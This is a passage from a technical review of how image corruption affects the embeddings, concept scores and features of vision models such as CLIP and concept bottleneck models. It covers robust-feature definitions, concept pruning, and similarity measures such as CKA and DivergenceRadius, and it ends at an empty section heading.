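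### Softmax and standardisation

A softmax turns the scores a₁ to a_K into

q_k = e^(a_k) / (e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_K))

so differences between scores become ratios between outputs. How strongly it reacts depends on the scale of the scores. With CLIP's factor of 100, a fall of 0.01 in the cosine for one class divides that class's odds by e, or about 2.7. In DCBM's softmax over 2,048 nearly equal scores, the same fall lowers an output by only about 1%.

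Standardisation then subtracts a concept's mean on clean images and divides by its standard deviation. For the cockatoo photograph that DCBM misclassified after random pixel dropout, Zhang and colleagues report that the top concept's softmax output fell from 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁴. Because the concept's standard deviation was 3 × 10⁻⁵, standardisation turned this fall of 8 × 10⁻⁵ into a drop from +4.4 to +1.6.

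The softmax output fell by about 12% and the standardised activation by about 64%. The larger figure is more informative because standardisation subtracts the concept's mean output, much as centring removes the common part before the cosine is computed. Calculated from the rounded numbers, that mean is about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, which an average image would produce anyway. Only the remaining 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of the uncorrupted output distinguished this photograph, and corruption removed more than half of it.

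Zhang and colleagues attribute DCBM's especially severe reordering to this division by a very small spread. But the small spread can't be the whole explanation. When the scores are nearly equal, the softmax is close to

q_k ≈ (1 + a_k − ā) / K

where ā is the average score. It divides both the shift and the clean spread by K, and the standardisation cancels that factor. If the softmax's denominator hardly changed, the cockatoo concept's raw score fell by about 0.13, from roughly 4 spreads above its mean to fewer than 2, so standardising the raw scores would have given a similar drop. What matters is the size of the shift relative to the concept's normal variation. DCBM also differs from the other two models in where its concepts come from, and removing its softmax and measuring the reordering again would separate the two explanations.

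Standardisation can reorder concepts even without a softmax. Suppose corruption lowers two concept scores by 0.02 each. If one score has a spread of 0.01 across clean images and the other has a spread of 0.05, the first falls by 2 standardised units and the second by only 0.4. Concepts with a small clean spread are therefore the most likely to jump up or down the ranking.

Dividing a concept's score by its spread, σ, only changes the units, and training can compensate by adjusting the head's weights. But training also penalises large weights, so the head may not fully compensate. A weight of 1 on a standardised score equals a weight of 1/σ on the original score, so the head can rely heavily on concepts with small spreads while incurring little penalty. When corruption shifts those concepts' scores, the effect on the decision is large. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the accuracy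 loss comes from this.

The softmax also makes the damage hard to notice from the overall size of the activations, because its outputs always add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues found that even at severity 5, the length of the output vector changed by less than 0.1% and its entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread, by less than 0.001.

### How the head combines gains and losses

When a feature switches off, each class score loses that feature's activation times its weight. If the weight is negative, the score rises, so losing a feature can raise a wrong class's score as well as lower the right one's. In the earlier invented example, the clean photograph has a cockatoo score of 5.4, including 2.0 from white plumage and 1.9 from a crest. If the egret score is 2 times the plumage activation minus 1.5 times the crest activation, it starts at 4.0 − 2.85 = 1.15. When the crest feature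 drops to zero, the cockatoo score falls to 3.5 and the egret score rises to 4.0. The egret now scores higher than the cockatoo, even though the plumage activation is unchanged, because the crest no longer lowers the egret score.

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, measured how such positive and negative contributions combine in a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of cats and dogs. The network's last layer has 512 channels, which are neurons in the terms used here. Shu made small edits to either the animal or the background in 444 photographs and divided the channels by the sign of their weight for the predicted class. If the edit changes the class score by P through the positive-weight channels and by N through the negative-weight ones, their interaction is

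R = (P + N)² / (P² + N²)

R is above 1 when the two changes reinforce each other and below 1 when they partly cancel. It averaged 1.09 for edits to the animal and 0.91 for edits to the background. Random divisions into groups of the same size gave background values 0.79 higher on average, so the cancellation, though modest, depends on the signs the network learned. A network can therefore keep plenty of information about the background while limiting its effect on the answer.

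Under the most severe blur, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. R for the background also fell, from 0.91 to 0.62, which means that a larger share of the contributions cancelled. But the squared net effect of the background edits rose by about 60%, because the opposing contributions grew by more than the extra cancellation could offset. Someone who measured only cancellation would have concluded that the blurred network was better protected from the background.

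Shu also found that the same neurons can support one comparison between classes and oppose another. In a vision transformer, a 10% reduction in the response of 384 neurons to a background edit increased the edit's average effect on one pair of classes and decreased it on another in the same run. The changes were tiny, at most about 0.0002 logits for this group, but they show why a feature can be called helpful or harmful only for specific classes.

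Adding up many features also averages out independent errors. If m features contribute equally and have independent errors, the class score grows in proportion to m, while the typical total error grows only in proportion to √m. Using four times as many features therefore halves the relative error. Averaging doesn't reduce a shift that all the features share, and it helps less when the head has few non-zero weights.

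### Blurring the parts of an aircraft

The most direct test of whether a lost feature matters is to damage the part of an image that activates it, and then to remove the feature alone. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did both with a ConvNeXt classifier that recognised 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last stage produces a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, one for each image patch, which are averaged before the final layer. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units on these vectors and chose eight units that responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings.

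For each unit, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most strongly. Sharma blurred either the patch alone or the 3 by 3 block around it, and blurred a random patch or block in the same photograph as a control. In a separate test, Sharma set the unit to zero and left the photograph intact. The table shows averages over the eight units. Drops in the correct class's score are in logits.

| Intervention | Drop in the unit's activation | Drop in the class score | Predictions changed |
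|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the unit's patch | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.5% |
| Blur the block around the unit's patch | 1.58 | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random block | 0.29 | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the unit to zero at its patch | to zero | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the unit to zero at all 49 patches | to zero | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring the region that activates a unit lowers both the unit's activation and the class score several times as much as blurring a random region does. But the lost activation explains very little of the lost score. Removing the unit across the whole photograph lowered the score by 0.098 logits, about 1/46 of the drop from blurring the region, and never changed a prediction. Blur damages many features, and a drop in any one feature's activation is mostly a sign of that wider damage.

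The results for individual units support this reading. Blurring the block around flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing, lowered the unit's activation by 1.46 and changed 54% of predictions. For a unit that responded to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737, blurring lowered the activation by 1.81 but changed only 4% of predictions. The drop in a feature's activation was therefore a poor guide to its importance.

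Sharma picked the eight units by hand, and removing them one at a time can underestimate the effect of a concept that several units share. Averaging over 49 patches also dilutes changes at a single patch. The experiment does not show how much accuracy a classifier would lose if corruption switched off dozens of related units together.

### When the features change and the answer holds

Sparse autoencoder features can change a great deal while a simpler readout of the same network stays accurate. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed a single token in short texts given to three language models. When they chose the token adversarially, only about 20–30% of the active features stayed the same. They also trained linear probes on the models' own activations to detect a broad property of each text, such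 as whether a news headline was about business. Changing the token raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points across twelve combinations of model and dataset, and made no difference in four of them.

Li and colleagues also replaced one word with a synonym, which is closer to an ordinary disturbance because it isn't optimised to do harm. On average, 66–73% of the active features stayed the same, depending on the model and autoencoder. If 70% stay the same, the Jaccard overlap is only 0.54, because each lost feature is replaced by a new one and both count against the overlap. Yet none of the most strongly activated features they tracked switched off. We would expect this from thresholds and top-k selection, which mostly affect features near the cutoff.

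Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks don't substantially alter the language model's internal representations, but their probes support a narrower claim, because a probe for one broad property can succeed even if much of the rest of the activation has changed. Some feature changes may also be correct, since a feature that responds to a particular word should switch off when a synonym replaces that word.

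*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) compares internal changes with decisions more completely. It studies a spiking neural network, whose neurons emit a pulse, or spike, when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. The network recognises 35 spoken commands from counts of sound events in 5-millisecond intervals. Dikmen took 100 recordings and tested every version in which one count moves to a neighbouring interval, 725,070 in total.

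The predicted command stayed the same in 96.4% of these versions, but the activity of the network's final block changed in 88% of those cases. The median change was 0.65 times the length of the clean activation vector. If the clean and changed vectors were equally long, this would be a cosine of 0.79, not far above the average for CLIP embeddings under severe corruption. Thresholds throughout the network had evidently turned a minimal change in timing into a large change in internal activity.

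The size of the internal change barely predicted its effect. The median size was 0.70 for changes that made a correct answer wrong and 0.65 for those that did not affect the answer. Among versions with any change in the final block, the size of that change had a typical correlation of 0.05 with how far the correct command's lead moved. The direction of the change matters far more than its size here, as it does for an embedding and a linear head.

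Some internal changes can't affect the answer. Dikmen tested two more networks that classify a recording from the number of spikes each final neuron sends, both in total and within each of four time windows. If a spike moves within its window, the counts and therefore the class scores stay exactly the same. This happened in 6.9% and 5.6% of the roughly 1.3 million versions tested on each network. In another 79–80%, the counts changed but the predicted command did not.

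Internal changes still caused errors in the main network. For versions that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Dikmen replaced one branch's output with its output for the clean recording and let the remaining layers run as usual. Depending on the branch, this restored the correct answer in 79–93% of cases, averaged over recordings. Of the 84 recordings that the network had classified correctly, only 13 had any harmful version, and five of those accounted for 93% of all harmful versions. Moving a single count is the smallest change the input allows, so these results don't show how often the answer would stay the same under background noise or with a poor microphone.

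## Which features survive corruption, and what keeping only those achieves

Corruption changes some features much more than others, which suggests building the classifier on the features that change least. Two groups of researchers tried this in 2026, one with the early filters of ordinary image classifiers and the other with the concepts of concept bottleneck models. Both improved accuracy on corrupted images, but most of the gains were small, and the features that changed least were not always the most useful.

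### Robust features under attack

The term "robust feature" comes from research on adversarial perturbations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. Take two classes with the labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let u be an image. A feature is useful if

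E[y f(u)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over the dataset. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has changed every image in the most harmful way permitted:

E[min_δ y f(u + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ ranges over the permitted changes and γ is above zero. Useful features that fail this condition are non-robust.

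Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features can be enough to classify images. They altered each training image very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it as that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images still classified ordinary test images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in real photographs. Later work disputes how far this explanation goes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are truly useful, because if they were, one would expect a network to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for.

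### Robust features under corruption

Fog and blur have no attacker, so a definition for them can compare the clean and corrupted images directly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, treat each channel of a network's layer as a feature. If z is the channel's response to a clean image u, and ẑ is its response to the corrupted image h(u), the feature is γ-robust when

‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖u − h(u)‖ < γ

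A smaller γ is now stricter, whereas in the adversarial definition a larger γ is stricter. Yang and colleagues also drop the class label, defining robustness purely as stability and testing its connection with accuracy separately.

The ratio measures how far a feature moves per unit of change in the pixels. In the ImageNet images that Zhang and colleagues used, severity-5 fog changed the pixels about four times as much as severity-5 JPEG compression, so a feature that moved equally far under both would count as about four times as robust to fog. This doesn't affect comparisons between features under the same corruption.

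Yang and colleagues computed the ratio throughout a ResNet-18. The share of robust features fell from the first stage to the later ones under both Gaussian noise and fog, and other corruptions gave similar results. The trend is plausible, since Kang and colleagues also found that the effects of unfamiliar inputs accumulate from layer to layer. But the ratio depends on the scale of the activations. If deeper layers still have larger activations after Yang and colleagues normalise the norms, fewer of their features will fall below a fixed γ even when no information has been lost. The decline is therefore weak evidence that deeper features are less useful on corrupted images.

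To test whether stable features matter to the rest of the network, Yang and colleagues ranked the channels of the first stage by their average ratio. They set either the more stable or the less stable half to zero, then trained a linear classifier on the network's output for clean images and measured the gap between its accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Keeping the more stable half gave a narrower gap across the 15 standard corruptions, both in the full network and at three intermediate depths. Because the experiment intervenes on the features, it is better evidence than a correlation. However, a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy on corrupted images, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap.

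### Building a network on its steadier filters

Yang and colleagues turned this finding into a training method called Suppress and Diversify. It works on the filters of the first stage, which are small grids of weights that the network slides over the image to produce its channels. During the first few rounds of training, the method compares the filters' responses to clean images with their responses to copies with altered contrast and added noise. It saves the set of filters with the best score, keeps the more stable half of that set, and replaces the rest with altered copies of the stable ones. It alters each copy by shuffling the filter's colour channels and then flipping or transposing the grid. The first-stage filters then stay fixed while the rest of the network trains as usual.

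With this method, a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 72.4, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100, but its accuracy on clean images also fell, from 75.7% to 74.5%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that stabilising some features may suppress others that help on clean images. A few networks avoided this trade-off, including VGG19, an older classifier, which gained 2 points on clean images and also improved on corrupted ones.

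Choosing stable filters accounted for about a third of the accuracy gain in a ResNet-18 tested on ImageNet-C. The selection step alone raised accuracy from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the altered copies raised it to 34.8%. When Yang and colleagues repeated the full method with eight random seeds, accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, so the 0.6-point gain from selection could easily be chance. The full method beat the original network with every seed.

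The method also stops working when applied deeper in the network. At the deepest position tested, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 30.6%, below that of the unmodified ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues conclude that the repair has to come before non-robust features spread to later layers. The way the copies are altered may also contribute to the failure. Shuffling the three colour channels of an edge detector produces another plausible edge detector, but in a deeper layer the same operation mixes up which of many earlier features each weight applies to.

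The benefit varies with the corruption. In a ResNet-50 trained with a longer, more modern recipe, the corruption error fell from 67.5 to 57.0 for Gaussian noise but rose from 48.8 to 52.5 for fog. Gains on synthetic corruption also carried over poorly to real weather. Yang and colleagues tested six networks that label every pixel of a street scene. All six improved by 3.0 to 6.3 points on synthetically corrupted scenes. On photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, four changed by 0.3 points or less, and the other two gained 1.6 and 3.8.

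### How far each concept moves

Zhang and colleagues measured stability concept by concept. Write x for the embedding of a clean image and x_fs for the embedding of the same image under corruption f at severity s. The shift of concept k is

d_k = (1/50) Σ_f Σ_s E |a_k(x_fs) − a_k(x)|

where a_k is the concept's score before any softmax or standardisation, E is the average over images, and the sums run over ten corruptions and five severities. Since each score is a dot product with some vector w_k, the difference between the bars is w_k·(x_fs − x). A concept therefore has a low d_k if its direction is nearly at right angles to the movements that corruption causes, or if w_k is short.

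In all three models, the distribution of d_k has a single peak and a long tail of fragile concepts, with no natural dividing line between stable and unstable ones. For DCBM's 2,048 ImageNet concepts, the peak is near 0.05 and the tail extends to about 0.12, so the most fragile concepts move only two to three times as far as a typical one.

Zhang and colleagues describe the ranking as largely shared across corruptions. A ranking from a single corruption has a correlation of 0.65 to 0.71 with the averaged ranking, so a concept may be stable under noise but not under fog. They also left out each corruption in turn, ranked the concepts on the other nine, retrained the head on the most stable ones, and tested it on the omitted corruption. On average, accuracy still rose for every model on both datasets, by 0.4 to 9.0 points. Some of the ten corruptions are similar, such as pixel dropout and salt-and-pepper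 noise, so the omitted one was not always entirely new.

DCBM's concepts are crops from training images. The most stable concepts tend to be large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the most fragile are small, low-resolution slivers. CLIP resizes every crop so that its shorter side is 224 pixels. About half of DCBM's crops are smaller than that, so enlarging them makes them blurry. The correlation between d_k and the original length of the shorter side is −0.56.

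Zhang and colleagues then tested whether low resolution causes the fragility. They shrank the crops of stable concepts to 16 pixels on the shorter side and re-embedded them. The typical d_k rose from 0.044 to 0.106, close to the end of the fragile tail, while re-embedding the original crops changed nothing. The embedding of a blurry crop probably represents the blur as well as the object, so when corruption makes a photograph look degraded, its score on such a concept would change even though the object is the same. This would also explain why crop size matters a lot under noise and blur but little under occlusion and dropout.

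### Retraining on the stable concepts

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the concepts with the lowest d_k and retrained the head on clean images. As a control, they did the same with random subsets of equal size. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on corrupted images changed from that of the original model, averaged over the ten corruptions at severity 3.

| Model and dataset | Concepts kept | Most stable concepts | Random concepts |
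|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 1,200 of 2,048 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| DCBM, CUB | 256 of 1,024 | +9.5 | −1.7 |
| Label-free, CUB | 206 of 329 | +3.2 | −1.2 |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 84 of 112 | +1.8 | −2.1 |

Models limited to random subsets of the concepts always did worse than the original model, so the gains come from which concepts remain, not from having fewer of them. Pruning lowered scores on clean ImageNet images by 0.2 to 0.5 points. On clean CUB images, the drop was about half a point for DCBM and the Label-free model, but 1.6 points for the Post-hoc model, almost as much as that model gained on corrupted images.

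Before pruning, corruption lowers DCBM's accuracy on CUB by 41 points, 18 more than the linear probe's. Pruning removes about 10 of those 18 points. On ImageNet, it reduces DCBM's loss from 24.7 to about 23 points, which matches the probe's loss. Better concepts can thus prevent much of the extra loss that the concept model adds, but the larger loss that it shares with the probe remains. Even after pruning, DCBM classifies only 45% of the corrupted CUB images correctly, compared with 59% for the probe.

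The size of the embedding may help explain why the gains are so much smaller on ImageNet, though nobody has tested this. With 1,200 or 3,600 concepts for 512 dimensions, the pruned head can still form almost any linear classifier it could form before. Pruning only changes which classifiers the penalty on large weights favors. On CUB, all three models end up with fewer than 512 concepts, so the head can no longer use some unstable directions at all.

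Retraining the head is essential. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original head and fixed the pruned concepts at their average values, accuracy collapsed, because the head had learned its weights for the full set of concepts together. Heads trained with one quicker recipe scored 4 to 11 points lower on corrupted ImageNet images even with every concept available, and pruning would have looked far more effective against that baseline. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using each model's original recipe, which reproduced the original accuracy on the full set.

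Part of DCBM's advantage comes from crop resolution. With only 200 ImageNet concepts, the most stable ones beat a random subset by 4.7 points. Keeping the concepts with the largest crops, which requires no corrupted images, beat it by 2.5 points, and ranking by d_k with the effect of resolution removed beat it by 3.1 points. Resolution therefore explains about half of the advantage at this size. However, a DCBM with 200 concepts is less accurate than the full model, and the share could differ at the 1,200 concepts in the table.

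The two rankings also place different concepts at the top. The Jaccard overlap between their top 400 or 800 concepts was 0.13 to 0.36, while two unrelated rankings would overlap by 0.11 at 400 and 0.24 at 800.

### Why the most stable features are not the best ones

A feature with the value 0.3 for every image has a d_k of zero but gives the classifier no information. A channel that never responds is likewise perfectly robust under Yang and colleagues' definition. The adversarial definition excludes both because it requires a robust feature to predict the class.

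An absolute shift also depends on the units, so multiplying a feature by ten makes its d_k ten times as large. This was a problem for the Post-hoc model on CUB, because training leaves the lengths of its concept vectors arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues therefore ranked that model's concepts by d_k/σ_k, where σ_k is the standard deviation of the concept's score on clean images.

Dividing a feature's shift by its standard deviation σ_k puts features on a common scale but doesn't measure how well they separate the classes. Suppose a background brightness feature has a standard deviation of 0.20 and shifts by 0.02, while a crest feature has a standard deviation of 0.30 and shifts by 0.09. Brightness is more stable with or without this division. But if average brightness differs by only 0.01 between cockatoos and egrets, the shift is twice the difference between the classes. If the average crest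 value differs by 0.50, the classes remain far apart after a shift of 0.09.

The measure d_k also does not distinguish a common shift from a random one. It is the same for a feature that rises by 0.05 in every corrupted image as for one that rises by 0.05 in half of them and falls by 0.05 in the rest. A new offset in the head would correct only the common shift.

There is some evidence that selecting for stability discards useful features. On clean ImageNet images, the Post-hoc model was 0.2 to 2.1 points less accurate with its most stable concepts than with random subsets of the same size. Yang and colleagues provide clearer evidence by varying the share of stable filters that their method keeps in a ResNet-18 before it fills the remaining places with altered copies.

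| Share of filters kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 69.2% | 32.9% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 34.3% |
| 30% | 68.4% | 35.3% |
| 15% | 66.0% | 34.6% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 28.2% |

The first stage has 64 filters, so keeping 5% means building the whole stage from about three. These are the most stable filters in the network, but using only them in this stage makes the network less accurate than the original, even on corrupted images. The differences between 15% and 50% are too small to identify a best value, given how much the results vary with the random seed.

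### Finding the same features in different images

A feature can also be stable if it matters for a class whichever images one examines. Researchers look for such features in circuits, small parts of a network that can produce a behaviour on their own, such as recognising crocodiles. A common method scores every channel on images of the class and keeps the highest-scoring ones, but which channels it keeps can change a good deal with the choice of images.

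Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ran this method on 1,000 random subsets of each class's images, leaving out each image with probability p = 0.6. They kept only channels that the method selects in more than a share τ = 0.95 of such subsets. They proved that the decision to keep a channel stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, if anyone adds, removes or replaces up to

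r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

images, rounded down. With these values, r is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change of one image.

Anani and colleagues then tested a ResNet-101 on shifted images with every channel outside the circuit switched off. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the full network was right 7% of the time, the ordinary circuits 60% and the certified circuits 94%. On blurred ImageNet images, the figures were 57%, 72% and 92%.

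Each circuit only had to classify images of its own class, which makes these figures much less impressive. A circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, and choosing the right circuit for a new photograph would require already knowing what it shows. The blurred images also cover only one mild corruption, defocus blur at severity 2. In a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about 2 points on any dataset.

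A second test avoids the need to know the class in advance. Anani and colleagues searched for the circuits again using the shifted images, and compared the selected channels with those from ImageNet. The channels from the two searches generally overlapped more for certified circuits than for ordinary ones, most clearly on ImageNet-A and on a set of six classes in unusual settings, poses and weather. Channels that matter consistently across subsets of ordinary images therefore tend to matter again in unusual ones. Their activations could still change a lot, because the overlap doesn't measure them.

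Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features sometimes improve classification of shifted images and sometimes worsen it. Olson and colleagues trained one linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings and another on SAE features computed from those embeddings, then tested both on four shifted versions of ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points the SAE features gained or lost relative to the embeddings.

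| Encoder | Original test images | New photographs | Sketches | ImageNet-A | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −1.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

Accuracy rose in only five of the twelve shifted tests, although Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation. CLIP's gain on new photographs is about the same as its gain on the original test images, so it reflects a better classifier overall and not greater robustness. Olson and colleagues suggest that the ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet and its features were less general.

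None of these tests used synthetic corruption, and all used the full set of SAE units instead of only the stable ones. The large loss on artistic renditions agrees with the earlier result from Prasse and colleagues, in which a concept model built on SAE features lost far more accuracy on such images than DCBM did.

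## Measuring stability of the whole embedding and of single features

Two measures of stability can disagree about which of two corruptions does more damage. Measures of the whole embedding predict average accuracy well but are much less reliable for single images, and feature measures depend on which features the researcher chose. The change in the margin between a class's score and the scores of competing classes is most directly linked to the decision, but it applies to only one classifier head.

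### Cosine similarity and retrieval

Cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, and it is hard to compare between encoders because their baseline similarities differ. In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used text encoders, BERT and SimCSE, by replacing about 90% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in 3,000 sentences with synonyms. The average cosine between the original and altered sentences was 0.79 for BERT and 0.81 for SimCSE, so the two encoders looked about equally stable. But when they used each altered sentence to search for its original among all 3,000, the original came first in 46% of searches with BERT and 84% with SimCSE. BERT probably places unrelated sentences closer together than SimCSE does, which would make a cosine of 0.79 less distinctive.

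The centred cosine similarity, (c − b)/(1 − b), corrects only for the average baseline b, whereas retrieval compares each corrupted input with every other input. But retrieval accuracy depends on how many other inputs there are and how similar they look, and it stays close to 100% under mild corruption. Retrieval also tests whether the embedding still identifies the particular input, which a classifier may not need.

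Even within one encoder, two kinds of corruption can give the same average cosine but different retrieval accuracy. Heydari and colleagues trained a small network that makes BERT's embeddings more stable. With this network, deleting half of the content words gave an average cosine of 0.86 and retrieval accuracy of 88%. Replacing 80% of the content words with synonyms gave the same cosine, but retrieval accuracy was 93%.

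### DivergenceRadius

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured stability over a range of settings, such as JPEG compression at several quality levels. Take the embeddings of all versions of one image, including the original, each with length 1. Their cosine measure uses the two versions that are furthest apart:

R_cos = (1 − smallest cosine between any two versions) / 2

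DivergenceRadius is the radius r of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. DivergenceRadius and R_cos are both 0 when every version of the input has the same embedding, and larger values of either mean less stability. Liu and colleagues prefer DivergenceRadius because it reaches 1 whenever the embeddings are spread evenly around the sphere. For example, three embeddings in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have a radius of 1, but R_cos is only 0.75 because their smallest cosine is −0.5.

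In practice, the two measures contain almost the same information. With one clean and one corrupted image, the ball's diameter is the line between their embeddings, so

r = √((1 − c)/2)

which is 0.37 at a cosine of 0.72. With more versions, a classical result called Jung's theorem implies that r lies between √R_cos and about 1.41 times √R_cos.

The radius therefore shares the weaknesses of the raw cosine. Two unrelated photographs with a cosine of 0.47, CLIP's average on COCO, have a radius of 0.51, so a corrupted embedding can be unrelated to its image and still have only about half the maximum radius. Adding settings also can't lower the radius. For JPEG compression, Liu and colleagues found that it levelled off after about five equally spaced settings or 20 random ones. Radii from different ranges of severity aren't comparable.

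One of their experiments shows why stability alone is not enough. They retrained CLIP to bring the embeddings of JPEG-compressed images closer to those of the originals. Without a second training goal that kept the embeddings near their old positions, the average radius fell to 0.01, which is almost perfect stability, but CLIP's accuracy fell from about 68% to 0.16%. Either different images had collapsed onto nearly the same embedding, or the image embeddings had moved away from the text embeddings that serve as the classifier's weights. The radius can't distinguish these two cases, but measuring the cosine between unrelated images would reveal a collapse.

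### Linear CKA and high-variance directions

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole sets of embeddings. Let X be a table with one row for each clean image and one column for each of the embedding's numbers, and let X′ be the same table for the corrupted images. After subtracting the mean from every column, the linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend is

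CKA = ‖X′ᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖X′ᵀX′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent calculation is easier to picture. Compute the dot product of every pair of clean images, do the same for the corrupted images, and take the cosine between the two lists of dot products. CKA is therefore high when images that were close together before corruption are still close together afterwards.

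Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to compare different networks, whose neurons have no natural pairing. In ten copies of a network trained from different random starting points, CKA matched each layer with its counterpart 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the best older method they tested. Such comparisons require CKA to stay the same when either set of embeddings is rotated, which is a serious weakness when the head is frozen. If corruption swapped the "crest" and "sky" coordinates in every image, CKA would be exactly 1, but the head would use the sky value as the crest value. CKA also centres the columns, so adding the same vector to every corrupted embedding leaves it unchanged, even though this shift can change many decisions.

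In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) split the coordinates of a representation into random halves, computed the distances between samples in each half, and measured the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Rotating the representation reduced this correlation from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA stayed at 1.000. Rotation can change any measure based on individual neurons in the same way.

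CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting it as

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i λ′_j (u_i·u′_j)² / (√(Σ_i λ_i²) √(Σ_j λ′_j²))

Here λ_i is proportional to the variance along the i-th principal direction of the clean embeddings, and u_i is the vector of the images' positions along that direction, scaled to length 1. The primed symbols are the same quantities for the corrupted embeddings. Each match between a clean and a corrupted direction counts in proportion to the product of their variances.

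Suppose that the embeddings vary in only two directions, with a variance of 10 for the background and 1 for the class. If corruption deletes the class direction and leaves the background alone, then

CKA = 10² / (√(10² + 1²) × 10) = 0.995

All the class information is gone, but CKA has hardly changed. Deleting the background instead would reduce CKA to 0.10 and leave the class information intact. Raju observed a similar effect when removing the direction of greatest variance from real representations. CKA fell to 0.27, but the two halves of the coordinates still had a correlation of 0.95.

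Kornblith and colleagues consider this weighting an advantage, because the high-variance directions are the ones that separately trained networks share. The weighting is less suitable for studying corruption in CLIP, because the earlier cat and dog example suggests that the class can occupy a small part of the embedding.

### What similarity implies about decoding

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved an exact connection between CKA and linear classifiers. Let z be a list of target values, one for each of M images, such as +1 for cockatoos and −1 for egrets. They fit a linear readout w to the embeddings by maximising

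(1/M) z·(Xw) − (β/2) ‖w‖²

The first term rewards predictions that agree with the targets, and the second penalises large weights with strength β. The best readout is w = Xᵀz/(βM). A second readout, w′, is fitted to X′ with the same targets, and the two sets of predictions are compared using their dot product, (Xw)·(X′w′).

This dot product measures agreement on one task. Harvey and colleagues average it over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across images. When scaled to a maximum of 1, this average equals linear CKA. A high CKA therefore means that readouts of clean and corrupted embeddings agree on average across many tasks, most of which are arbitrary labellings of the images.

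The average can be high even when the readouts completely fail to agree on the task that matters. In the example with two directions, CKA is 0.995, but the agreement for targets that follow the class direction is zero, because the corrupted embeddings retain nothing that the second readout can use to predict them. Harvey and colleagues also derive the agreement for the worst possible task, but with centred embeddings this is never above zero, because a readout can't predict a target that is the same for every image. The agreement on a chosen task, such as separating the classes that a system has to recognise, is more useful.

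The theorem also assumes a new readout for each set of embeddings, but a frozen head applies its old weights to the corrupted ones. If CKA is high but accuracy falls sharply, corruption may therefore have rotated or shifted the embeddings, or damaged a low-variance direction that carries class information. Training a new probe on corrupted images would help distinguish these two cases.

Another popular measure, the Procrustes distance P, rotates one set of embeddings to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Let D be the average squared difference between the two readouts' predictions. For suitably scaled embeddings, Harvey and colleagues proved that

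P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

where R is roughly the number of dimensions over which the difference between the two tables of dot products is spread. A small P guarantees a small D, but the converse fails when R is large. At P = 1, D lies between 0.5 and 1.5 if R is 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 if R is 50. A change spread over many dimensions can alter the overall shape considerably while barely affecting the average task.

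### Five measures for single features

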